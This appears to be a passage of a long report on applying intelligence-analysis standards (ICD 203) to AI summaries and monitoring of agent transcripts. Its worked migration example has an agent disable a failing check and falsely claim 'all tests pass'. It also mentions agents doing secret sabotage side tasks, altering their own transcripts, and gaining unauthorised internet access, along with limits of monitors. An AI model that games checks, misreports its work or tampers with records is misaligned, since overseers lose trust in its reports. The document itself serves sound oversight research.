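| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
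| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that estimate is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads but have little confidence in a 50% estimate for a coup. Because readers may confuse the two, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

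Taylor and colleagues already use a scale like this in their report on how AI oversight may get worse. They rate each problem with a British yardstick, on which "likely" means 55–75%. The American range is 55–80%, so a reader who confuses the two scales will be only slightly wrong, but a summary should still specify which one it uses.

Even with a scale that assigns probabilities to words like "likely", readers can misjudge how those probabilities combine. If a conclusion depends on three independent conditions and each is "likely" (55–80%), the conclusion's probability is between 17% and 51% (0.55³ to 0.80³), a roughly even chance at best. A claim that an agent's work is finished often depends on several such conditions.

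According to War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, the Defense Intelligence Agency has two further rules for its analysts. They must write "likely" instead of "more likely", because "more likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2%. They must also assess events and actions instead of beliefs or mental states. The second rule would be useful in summaries of agents' work, since a transcript can show that an agent switched off a check but rarely shows why. "The agent tried to hide the failure" is a judgment about motive and needs its own evidence.

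The third standard defines an assumption as something the writer supposes to support an argument. Analysts must state an assumption if the argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the evidence. They should also explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. McMahon adds that an AI tool must revise its assumptions in light of new information. In his surveillance example, if a later report showed that somebody else had been driving the car, the tool would have to withdraw its suggestion that the suspect was trying to lose the surveillance team.

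Under the fourth standard, analysts should give plausible alternative explanations and identify signs that would make each more or less probable. The sixth requires them to put their main message first and to acknowledge important information that counts against it. A report that relied on Curveball would therefore have had to mention the wall across the route his trailers supposedly took.

Under the seventh standard, analysts explain whether new information or different reasoning led to a new judgment. If an AI summary of an agent's conduct is alarming on Monday and the next is reassuring on Tuesday, the reader should likewise learn whether the agent's conduct changed or the developer just changed the summariser's instructions.

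### How a model differs from an analyst

An analyst usually has to infer hidden facts, such as a government's plans, and may never learn the truth. A summariser mostly describes events that a harness has recorded. This makes good sourcing much easier, because every sentence can cite a step number and there is no informant to protect. Fewer statements also need a probability. The record shows whether the agent ran the tests, so a summary should state that fact instead of saying "the agent probably ran the tests". Probabilities are useful for questions the transcript leaves open, such as why a test failed.

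Separating evidence from judgment is difficult, though, because an agent can produce its own evidence. It might write and run a script that prints "all checks passed". The harness will record that output as a tool result, although the agent chose the words. A summariser therefore needs to report who wrote a check as well as what it printed.

Developers can rerun and test a summariser in ways that would be impossible with a person, who would remember the first attempt. For instance, they could collect 100 claims the summariser called "likely" and check how many were true. If 67 were, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 75%, which fits the scale. An intelligence agency may wait years to find out whether its forecasts were right, and for some it never will.

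A developer can easily get ten alternative explanations from one model, but they are likely to share that model's blind spots. An office of analysts with different backgrounds is at least somewhat protected against this.

Analysts and AI models also have different incentives. ICD 203 relies partly on professional ethics, and it lets analysts complain in confidence to an official about politicization. A model has no career at stake, but training on people's approval can also push it towards answers they want to hear. The rule against avoiding difficult judgments for fear of being wrong may therefore be hard to enforce by instruction alone, so developers would have to test whether each new model follows it.

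A model can easily report what has changed if it has the previous report, but can't do so without it. Given that report, however, it may simply repeat the old conclusion. ICD 203 warns analysts about the same risk.

### A migration report, rewritten

Suppose that an agent has to move a shop's customer records to a new database and test the result. Its final message is "Migration complete, all tests pass." The transcript has 34 steps, and these are the ones that matter:

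| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | The agent opened the test plan, which lists five test files. |
| 20 | A count found 48,210 customers in both databases. |
| 24 | The project's own order check failed. It found 117 orders with no matching customer. |
| 25 | The agent wrote "probably old test data" and disabled the check. |
| 31 | The test tool ran 62 tests from four files, and all of them passed. |
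| 32 | The agent searched for the fifth file, which tests refunds, and did not find it. |
| 34 | The agent sent its final message. |

All 71 tests in the five files had passed in a rehearsal the day before, and so had the order check. The reader of the report has to decide whether to delete the old database.

Each standard leads to a different correction:

| Standard | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | "The test tool reported 62 passes (step 31). Only the agent's own remark supports the idea that the 117 orders are old test data (step 25)." |
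| 2. Uncertainty | "At least some of the 117 orders are likely (55–80%) to be real. Confidence in this is low because nobody has opened them." |
| 3. Evidence, assumption and judgment | "Evidence: the order check failed (step 24). The agent's assumption: these are old test data (step 25). Judgment: the new database is not yet safe to rely on." |
| 4. Alternatives | "The orders may be test data, may belong to customers lost in the move, or may come from people who signed up during it. Opening a few would probably settle this." |
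| 5. Implications | "Keep the old database for now. If the orders are real, it may hold the only record of who placed them." |
| 6. Argument and contrary information | "The customer counts match (step 20), which suggests a complete copy, but 117 orders have no customer (step 24)." |
| 7. Change | "Yesterday's rehearsal passed 71 tests and the order check. Today's run passed 62 tests and failed the order check." |
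| 8. Accuracy | "All 62 tests that ran passed (step 31). The refund tests did not run (step 32)." |
| 9. Visual information | A list of the six planned checks (five test files and the order check), with the result of each |

The standards overlap, and a usable report would merge them:

> The agent copied the customer data, but the migration still needs two checks. All 62 tests that ran passed (step 31), but the nine refund tests didn't run because their file was missing (step 32). The project's own order check found 117 orders with no matching customer (step 24). The agent assumed that these were old test data and disabled the check without opening the orders (step 25). The check passed in yesterday's rehearsal, so it is likely (55–80%) that at least some of the orders are real. Confidence in that estimate is low. The old database should stay in place until someone has looked at the orders.

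This is about 100 words instead of five. Reading 500 such reports a day would take more than three hours, so it would make sense to use the full form only for runs that departed from the plan.

None of this helps if the summariser overlooks step 25. Its report could cite a correct step number after every sentence and still leave out the disabled check. A fixed form would give some protection. If every report has to include a line for "checks disabled or changed", a summariser that missed the change must write "none". The omission then becomes a false statement, which a program can check against the transcript.

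### Summaries that cite the transcript

A November 2026 proposal, *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues), comes close to this. It covers pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone is supposed to review before accepting. The reviewer of an agent's pull request normally gets the changed lines and the agent's description. The paper cites a study of 23,247 such requests, in which the most common fault in the descriptions was claiming work that the changes did not contain.

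Their method would build a summary mainly from fixed rules instead of asking a model to write one. A program sorts the steps in the transcript into file views, searches, edits, test runs and so on. It then reports the checks that the agent ran after its last edit, who wrote them, their results and whether the agent modified any of them between runs. Every item cites its steps, and a second program confirms that those steps exist and contain the quoted text. The summary labels anything from the agent's reasoning as the agent's explanation.

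In the migration, rules like these should catch the disabled check, but the missing file is harder to catch. A simple rule that compares "all tests pass" with the recorded test runs would accept the claim because a run succeeded at step 31. To detect the missing file, the rule would also need the list of planned files from step 3.

Estes and colleagues also found that, of eleven kinds of information reviewers need, a transcript fully supplies only one, namely which agent, model and prompt produced the change. It partly supplies most of the others. For example, a transcript can show that a test passed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the test exercised the new code at all.

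There are no results from reviewers yet. In the planned experiment, the team will give people either the code changes alone, the raw transcript or the extracted summary, and count how often they approve a faulty change. That is a better measure than whether they like the summary. But a summary can only help people who open it, and the team cites a finding that about 80% of AI-assisted pull requests from people who aren't among a project's owners go through without an explicit review.

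### Ledgers that outlast the question

A summariser can't include every detail that someone may want later, because the questions aren't known when it writes the summary. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues tried to get around this in *Write Once, Check Many* (October 2026). One model reads each transcript once and writes a ledger, a factual record of the agent's actions with no verdict. When an organisation adopts a new rule, such as "do not email anyone the user did not mention", another model checks the ledger for violations without seeing the transcript. ICD 203's third standard separates evidence from judgment, and the ledger records only the evidence, leaving judgment to a later reader.

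They tested this on 900 transcripts from existing benchmarks, using the same fairly small model as writer and reader. The reader gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The results below are the probability that a run that broke the rule scored higher than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the reader had to find | From the ledger | From the full transcript |
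|---|---|---|
| One forbidden action | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| The same actions, with rules that don't name the tool | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Violations that depend on several facts | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Sabotage by agents operating a computer | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The first three rows come from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. The ledger did significantly better than the full transcript on four of eight sets of rules from three benchmarks, with no significant difference on the other four. It seems that a small model can have trouble following a long transcript, and that a good condensed version then helps. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the reader the full log of actions as well as the ledger, accuracy fell on two sets of rules.

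The saving depends on the number of rules. Writing a ledger costs about 32,000 tokens per transcript and checking it costs about 2,100, against about 30,000 for reading the transcript again. For *k* separate rules, the ledger is cheaper whenever

32,000 + 2,100*k* < 30,000*k*

which holds from the second rule onwards. With eight rules the ledger takes about a fifth of the tokens.

Ledgers share some weaknesses with other summaries. The best ledgers listed the recipient, amount or file next to the action in 71% of cases, and lost or misplaced it in the rest. A more structured version listed it correctly in only 30%, and in one case combined ten purchases into a single line without the amount needed to apply a spending rule. Ledgers did badly when the evidence was inside long files or command outputs, or depended on what an email said. They also sometimes failed to record whether the user or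 the agent had taken an action. In the migration, a ledger would probably mention the disabled check but might omit the 117 orders if they appeared deep in a long output.

If the ledger omits a fact, every later check omits it too, so the team advises organisations to keep the transcripts. Nobody has yet tested ledgers on agents that try to hide evidence from the writer.

### How well the standards work

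The standards are useful only if people can agree on whether a text meets them and if texts that meet them serve readers better. There is little evidence on either point.

The agencies grade their reports with a rating scale based on ICD 203. In a critique of that scale, van Gelder describes an experiment by his own research group, the SWARM Project. After two hours of training, fifteen people with experience marking university essays graded 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.366, meaning that roughly 37% of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. Researchers usually call a reliability below 0.40 poor.

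Averaging several raters helps, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters should have

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.366, this predicts 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. The experiment found 0.61 and 0.90. Leaving out the standard on visual information, which the raters applied very inconsistently, raised the figure for three raters to 0.76. The raters were not intelligence professionals, so real evaluators may agree more, but real reports are more complicated, which may reduce agreement.

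The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so asking one model to grade a summary three times would help much less than asking three people. Replacing broad questions with narrow ones would work better. Graders may disagree on whether a summary "properly distinguishes" evidence from assumptions, but they should seldom disagree on whether step 25 contains the words the summary quotes.

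The SWARM raters also worried about box-ticking. Working out what a report assumes takes effort, so a tired rater may just check that it lists some assumptions. The danger is greater when developers train a model on such grades, because the model could learn to label harmless assumptions carefully and leave out the one that matters.

It is also unclear whether high grades mean good analysis because, as van Gelder points out, there is no independent measure of quality to compare them with. In a second SWARM study, grades from the rating scale broadly matched those of the group's own experts. That is mildly encouraging, but both sets of grades are opinions about reasoning, and neither shows that well-graded reports are more often right.

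The National Intelligence University (2024) reports that some critics find the standards too elementary to contribute much. It also reports that defenders and many critics agree the standards improve on what came before, and that they raise the quality of the weakest analysis, though perhaps not of the best. Even that would help AI summaries a lot, because a report like "all tests pass" doesn't meet the minimum these standards set.

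The standards also leave room for dispute about who applies them. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 reports from the past decade to be retracted or substantially revised because they failed to meet standards for tradecraft and political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had picked them out of hundreds. The announcement alone doesn't show whether the agency's reviewers had missed serious faults for years or the later judgment was itself political.

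Readers can also take the same phrase to mean different odds. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates in the 1950s, described a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers interpret its terms as intended. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, asked 924 people to interpret statements that used ICD 203's terms. With no guidance, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Letting people click on a table of the ranges, or hover over a term to see its range, made little difference. Putting the range in brackets right after the term raised agreement to 66%. Any summariser could easily do the same, although a third of the interpretations still didn't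 match.

Techniques that are supposed to improve analysts' thinking have done worse. In analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst marks on a grid which evidence fits which hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who had learned the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method. But statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the error by 61%.

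This was one task with a small group, and ICD 203 calls for alternatives without prescribing a technique. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the claim in The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* that AI can now test rival hypotheses at scale. Doing so is only worthwhile if the method improves judgments. In an AI summary, alternatives are probably most useful for telling the reader what to look at next, as with the 117 orders.

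### AI drafts inside the agencies

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no humans were involved in writing it. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, but said they "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

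Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from thinking, though, because the drafter decides which caveats an official will see. The drafters of the Iraq estimate left out some important caveats at this stage. Checking drafts against the standards is a more promising job for a model, as long as a different model wrote the draft and the check covers the evidence as well as the wording.

According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. Open questions include how much confidence to attach to a machine's finding and how to separate it from an analyst's own judgment. CIA leaders are not inclined to wait for answers. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes Ratcliffe as saying that "we have to move fast" and that no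 approach to new technology is risk-free.

Federal News Network reports that a December 2024 standard covers how analysts should cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI. ICD 203 doesn't mention AI. McMahon proposes an amendment that would require analysts who use generative AI to still rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning and evidence. He also cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own, so analysts may find such a rule hard to follow.

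Some serving analysts worry about slower effects. In the September 2026 essay *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson argues that platforms that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, usually without causing an immediate error. The essay is about people, but a company could create the same problem by judging its summariser on how quickly reviewers get through reports.

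A more hopeful idea is to keep the work behind a report. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document usually leaves out the explanations an analyst rejected and the doubts about sources. AI tools could record them in a searchable log. In the migration example, the log would show whether the summariser had considered that the 117 orders might be real before it accepted the agent's explanation.

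## Checks that do not depend on the summary

In late 2020, reviewers in the US intelligence director's office graded reports on foreign threats to that year's election against the standards in ICD 203. They found no politicization or lack of objectivity. Barry Zulauf, the ombudsman who heard analysts' complaints about bias, looked instead at the emails, drafts and editing behind the reports, and interviewed people who had worked on them. In January 2021 he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that both officials and analysts had politicized the work.

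Both findings can be right, because the graders saw only the finished text. A report can cite its sources, express doubt and keep evidence apart from judgment even after somebody has removed an important paragraph. AI summaries have the same weakness. If a form includes a line for "checks disabled", the answer "none" looks the same whether or not the agent disabled any checks. Asking the summariser whether it left anything out only produces more text from the same writer. To check whether a summary is true, a reader needs evidence that the summariser did not select.

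### Reading transcripts at random

Hanyok and the WMD commissioners went back to the raw intelligence because something had gone wrong. They could explain how particular summaries failed, but not how often summaries fail. To estimate that, someone has to read records chosen at random.

If a share *p* of an agent's runs contains a certain problem and a reviewer reads *n* runs at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one problem is

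1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because each run has a chance of 1 − *p* of being free of it. For a 95% chance of including one, the reviewer needs roughly 3/*p* runs:

| Share of runs with the problem | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same formula to plan a different kind of check, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for AI-assisted research to see whether they understand it. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. Sampling requires few checks when a problem is that common, but it can't be the main protection against a problem that occurs in one run in a thousand.

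The sample should come from runs that the summary or monitor called clean. Reading flagged runs shows how many alerts were false, but not how many problems the monitor missed. Anthropic's reviewers open random interactions only after a report on a user appears to show a violation.

For example, a monitor might flag 200 of 10,000 runs, with 40 of the flags correct. A reviewer then reads 299 of the other 9,800 runs and finds no problems. The reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs contain a problem. But 1% of 9,800 is 98 runs, so the monitor may have caught only 40 of 138 problems, or 29%. Even this limited assurance takes about 100 hours of reading, at 20 minutes per transcript.

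The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises the problem, which can take expert knowledge, as it did with the fruit flies. A reviewer who notices a problem only half the time must check 598 runs instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of catching one that occurs in 1% of runs.

Reviewers can find more problems per hour by choosing where to look. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) is a guide by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues from the British and American government AI institutes, METR and elsewhere. They call it essential to explore raw transcripts but impractical to read them all. They suggest reading only the beginning and end of some, and sampling more transcripts from rare but important categories. They also recommend reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

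A targeted sample can't show how common a problem is, at least not without careful reweighting, so reviewers should still pick some transcripts at random. Bodkin and colleagues let their auditors drop a case they picked themselves, but require them to go through with any case picked at random. Without such a rule, a busy reviewer could skip the long and tedious transcripts, and the sample would no longer be random.

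Even small samples can expose common errors. *Soei* (2026) used a set of rules to label whether coding agents had checked their work after their last edit. For each version of the rules, the first author read the actions in 30 random episodes. In one episode, the agent had copied a script to a server without running anything, but the rules counted this as running the script. The author would not have noticed this from the overall rates. A random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including an error that affects 10% of cases, but only a 26% chance if the error affects 1%.

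### Second accounts

Agencies that disagree with a judgment in an American intelligence estimate can record a dissent, often in a footnote. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. Occasionally dissenters write a separate paper. In October 2020, two national intelligence officers wrote a memo presenting a view of China's activities around the US election that most analysts did not share.

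A dissent is less useful if readers can't tell how much support it has. The Washington Times (2021) reports that John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, complained that the agencies' main assessment of the election made the minority view on China look like the opinion of a single officer. The Iraq White Paper had a similar fault when it mentioned doubts about the aluminium tubes without naming the Department of Energy.

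Dissenters may also depend on the same evidence as everyone else, as the American agencies all did with Curveball.

Coverage of Zulauf's report shows why a second account can help. The Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies* blamed analysts. Defense One (2021) emphasised "undue influence" on intelligence assessments and blamed Trump's appointees. Both findings are in the report. Either article alone would leave a reader thinking that Zulauf had mainly blamed one side, but the difference between them would give the reader a reason to open the report, which is only 14 pages long.

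For an AI agent, the equivalent is to have another model write its own account from the transcript without seeing the first summary. OpenAI's layered monitoring uses several automated reviewers, but a later layer adds less if it starts from an earlier layer's alert.

How much a second summariser helps depends on whether it misses the same things. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of incidents that each summariser misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

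*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the rate at which both summarisers would miss an incident if their misses were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If each misses 10% of incidents, both miss 1% when their misses are independent, and 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the second summariser catches only 45% of the incidents that the first one missed, instead of 90%.

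Several recent studies have measured such correlations in AI models' judgments rather than their summaries. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs of open models judging the same true and false claims. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges, some of them the same model with different prompts, to check labels for products in online shops.

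| Study | Average correlation of errors | Incidents both would miss if each alone missed 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues (written answers) | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |

At these correlations, a second summariser would still catch more than half of what the first one missed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much more overlap in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. None of these studies tested whether two summarisers leave out the same incident from an agent's transcript. A company could measure that by planting incidents in test runs.

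Adding a third, fourth or ninth model helps less and less. A standard formula converts *k* judges with an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and at the same correlation between judges, adding more could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Part of this gap may come from the test, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

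Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. Using detectors that read the models' internal computations, they measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both detectors accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of detector it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *SynthAVE* reports a larger drop in correlation, from 0.53 between judges from the same family to 0.34 between judges from different families.

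Under the formula, if two summarisers each miss 10%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each summariser's miss rate at the original correlation lowers them to 2.0%. A company should therefore choose a second summariser mainly for how much it catches, and only then for how different it is. This approach has a limit, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

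Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. Every model got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong, whereas the correlations had predicted 2.3%. The evidence comes from few problems, but it suggests that some incidents would get past any number of summarisers.

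Taking a majority vote is usually the wrong way to use several accounts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The *SynthAVE* panel did beat all its members, so voting sometimes works. But if only one summary mentions a disabled check, a reviewer of agents can open the transcript instead of accepting the majority's answer.

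Using two summarisers takes more reading as well as more computing. If each reports a nonexistent incident in 5% of clean runs, the reviewer will needlessly open as many as 10% of clean runs.

The second account should not come from the agent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own, and that the effect is largest for incorrect code and harmful actions. Getting the account from a different model in a separate conversation avoids the most direct form of this bias.

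*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of research on how people and AI work together, uses one AI model to check the work of others. GPT-based agents select papers and extract their results. Claude Fable 5.1 then rechecks the decisions on a random sample of 30 papers at each of three steps. It agreed with 90% of the initial selections and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted results. The disagreements at the second step arose because Claude couldn't open the full paper, which shows how much a second check depends on access. The researchers also checked samples of 30 themselves, which was sensible because two models can make the same mistake.

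### Keeping the transcripts

Both random reading and second accounts are impossible once the raw record is gone. Louis Giles, defending the NSA's conduct over the Gulf of Tonkin in 2005, noted that its rules, "then, as now", allowed staff to destroy raw intercepts once the final report was out. That may be why the text about sacrificed "comrades" or "ships" is missing, along with many others from the period. However, Giles also suggested that the NSA might have given the material to the Defense Intelligence Agency for an official chronology.

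A rule like this lets the final report replace the evidence. That is reasonable if the report is accurate, but if it isn't, overseers no longer have the evidence they would need to find the errors.

AI companies have already benefited from keeping more records than they reviewed. Anthropic could search its old transcripts for unauthorised internet access, and could check its contractors' conversations after a setting had switched off the flags. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives a more direct comparison using BenchGuard, an AI auditor that looks for faults in the tests people give to agents. Adding full transcripts raised the share of known faults that one model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. On a second set of tests, which had only transcript summaries, the benefit was inconsistent. This is weak evidence, because the two sets differed in other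 ways and the first result could come from finding just one more fault, 11 out of 12 instead of 10.

Transcripts take up little storage. Even the 13-million-token research run would be only about 50 megabytes as plain text. The main drawback of keeping transcripts is that they can contain customers' messages, passwords and unpublished code, which a thief could steal or an employee could misuse. A company could limit the risk by restricting access and deleting most transcripts after a fixed period, while keeping a random sample and anything connected with an open investigation for longer.

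It also matters who can change the record. In the Hugging Face incident, agents experimented with altering their transcripts. Bodkin and colleagues recommend tamper-proof storage for the records of their audits, which would also suit transcripts. A common method stores each entry with a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the previous code. If someone edits step 25, the codes from that step onwards no longer match, and a copy of the latest code held elsewhere will reveal the change. This method does not detect false material that the agent produced during the run.

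The European Union's AI Act will make some record-keeping compulsory. Four of its articles matter most here. They distinguish the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. |
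| 19 | The provider must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. |
| 26 | The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. |

These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

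An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but an ordinary coding agent would not. Article 12 also requires logging of events relevant to risks and monitoring, which need not amount to a full transcript. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. Anthropic found one case of unauthorised internet access about seven months after it happened, and a company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then.

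Bodkin and colleagues point out that Article 14 doesn't properly specify how much the people in charge of oversight must understand. Nothing in these four articles requires them to read transcripts instead of summaries.

### Routine evaluation and a protected route for complaints

ICD 203 requires every US intelligence agency to evaluate its own reports regularly against the standards and send the results to the director's office each year. That office also chooses subjects or regions each year, reviews reports on them from across the agencies, and sends its findings to Congress. It grades hundreds of reports, interviews hundreds of senior readers and sends a confidential survey to thousands of analysts and managers.

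An AI company could similarly grade a fixed number of summaries every month, including some from runs that caused no concern. The graders would need the transcripts, or they would miss the same kinds of problems as the reviewers who found nothing wrong with the election reports. A confidential survey could ask reviewers and engineers whether anyone had pressured them to soften a summary or drop an alert. Such a programme takes staff time every month, and people who know what the graders look for may learn to meet the criteria without writing more accurate summaries.

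The ombuds (called the "ombudsman" when Zulauf held the job) handles problems that grading misses. The current version of ICD 203 requires the ombuds to be a senior executive with no other job in the director's office. Analysts from other agencies must complain within their own agency before going to the ombuds, unless they believe an internal complaint would expose them. The ombuds can open an inquiry and recommend changes, and keeps complaints confidential unless they involve serious misconduct or breaches of law or ethics.

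Zulauf's inquiry, for example, uncovered problems on the officials' side. Talking points for a March 2020 briefing misrepresented the agencies' agreed views, and he could not find anyone who admitted writing them. The man who delivered the briefing had assumed the points were agreed because senior staff had presented them to him that way. Later, the acting director, Richard Grenell, delayed a memo on election security for weeks, and the memo was edited in ways that appeared politically motivated.

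One of the disputed changes moved the gaps in the intelligence to the front of that memo. Analysts thought this buried what the agencies did know. The official responsible said that explaining what was unknown was good practice, and analysts are supposed to acknowledge gaps under ICD 203. Zulauf could not tell from the wording which of them was right, and so needed the emails and interviews.

Some China analysts were reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies and didn't want to support them. The October memo with the alternative view came out even though CIA managers pressed officials to withdraw their support for it. Some of those officials were on loan from the CIA and would have to go back there.

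Zulauf also found a less deliberate problem. Analysts working on Russia had a written guide to terms such as "influence" and "interference", but those working on China did not, so the two groups could describe similar acts differently. Similarly, if two AI monitors define "bypassing a restriction" differently, one team's agents could look much worse than another's.

The ombuds had limits. Zulauf reported two months after the election, without interviewing Grenell or his staff, who had left the office and were outside his authority. He could recommend changes but not order them, although Ratcliffe accepted them. Under the current rules, the ombuds is also only partly independent of management, because the ombuds reports to the deputy director who oversees the application of the standards and the evaluation programme. Later that year, Zulauf (2021) wrote that objectivity depends on formal processes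 and, sometimes, "personal courage". A protected route for complaints should reduce the need for courage but can't remove it.

### Who could do this at an AI company

People who write intelligence reports can complain, but an AI summariser can't be expected to report that someone has rewritten its instructions to make its summaries less alarming. The people around it therefore need a way to complain, including engineers who change the instructions, reviewers who read alerts and contractors who see the raw conversations.

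Their complaints could go to an employee who reports to the board and has no role in research, products or monitoring. This employee would know the company's systems and could act quickly, but would still depend on the company for a salary. An outside assessor would be more independent, provided the company gave them enough access.

Companies have begun to give outsiders access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,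 Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, had already argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, including whether its monitors cover every place it uses those models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the argument is sound. An assessor who sees only the finished model can't check how the company summarises that model's behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the related criticism that even the best outside assessments of AI lack auditors who draw extensively on non-public information, as is standard in more established industries.

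Assessors also need to be able to publish unwelcome findings. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what independent auditors published. OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information. That concern is legitimate, because a full account of a monitoring system would help people evade it. A company could address it by cutting only listed kinds of secrets and letting the assessor send the full text to a regulator. Zulauf was able to send his findings to a Senate committee and offer its members the classified details separately.

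Whoever hears the complaints, a company should keep the people who improve the summariser apart from those who benefit when its summaries are reassuring:

| Job | Who could do it | Who should not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the summariser | A monitoring team that the company judges on how many planted problems its summaries report | The team waiting to release the model |
| Drawing and reading the random sample | Reviewers from outside the monitoring team | The monitoring team, because a clean sample makes its own work look good |
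| Hearing complaints | An ombuds who reports to the board, or an outside assessor | Anyone who manages the people complaining or decides when to release the model |

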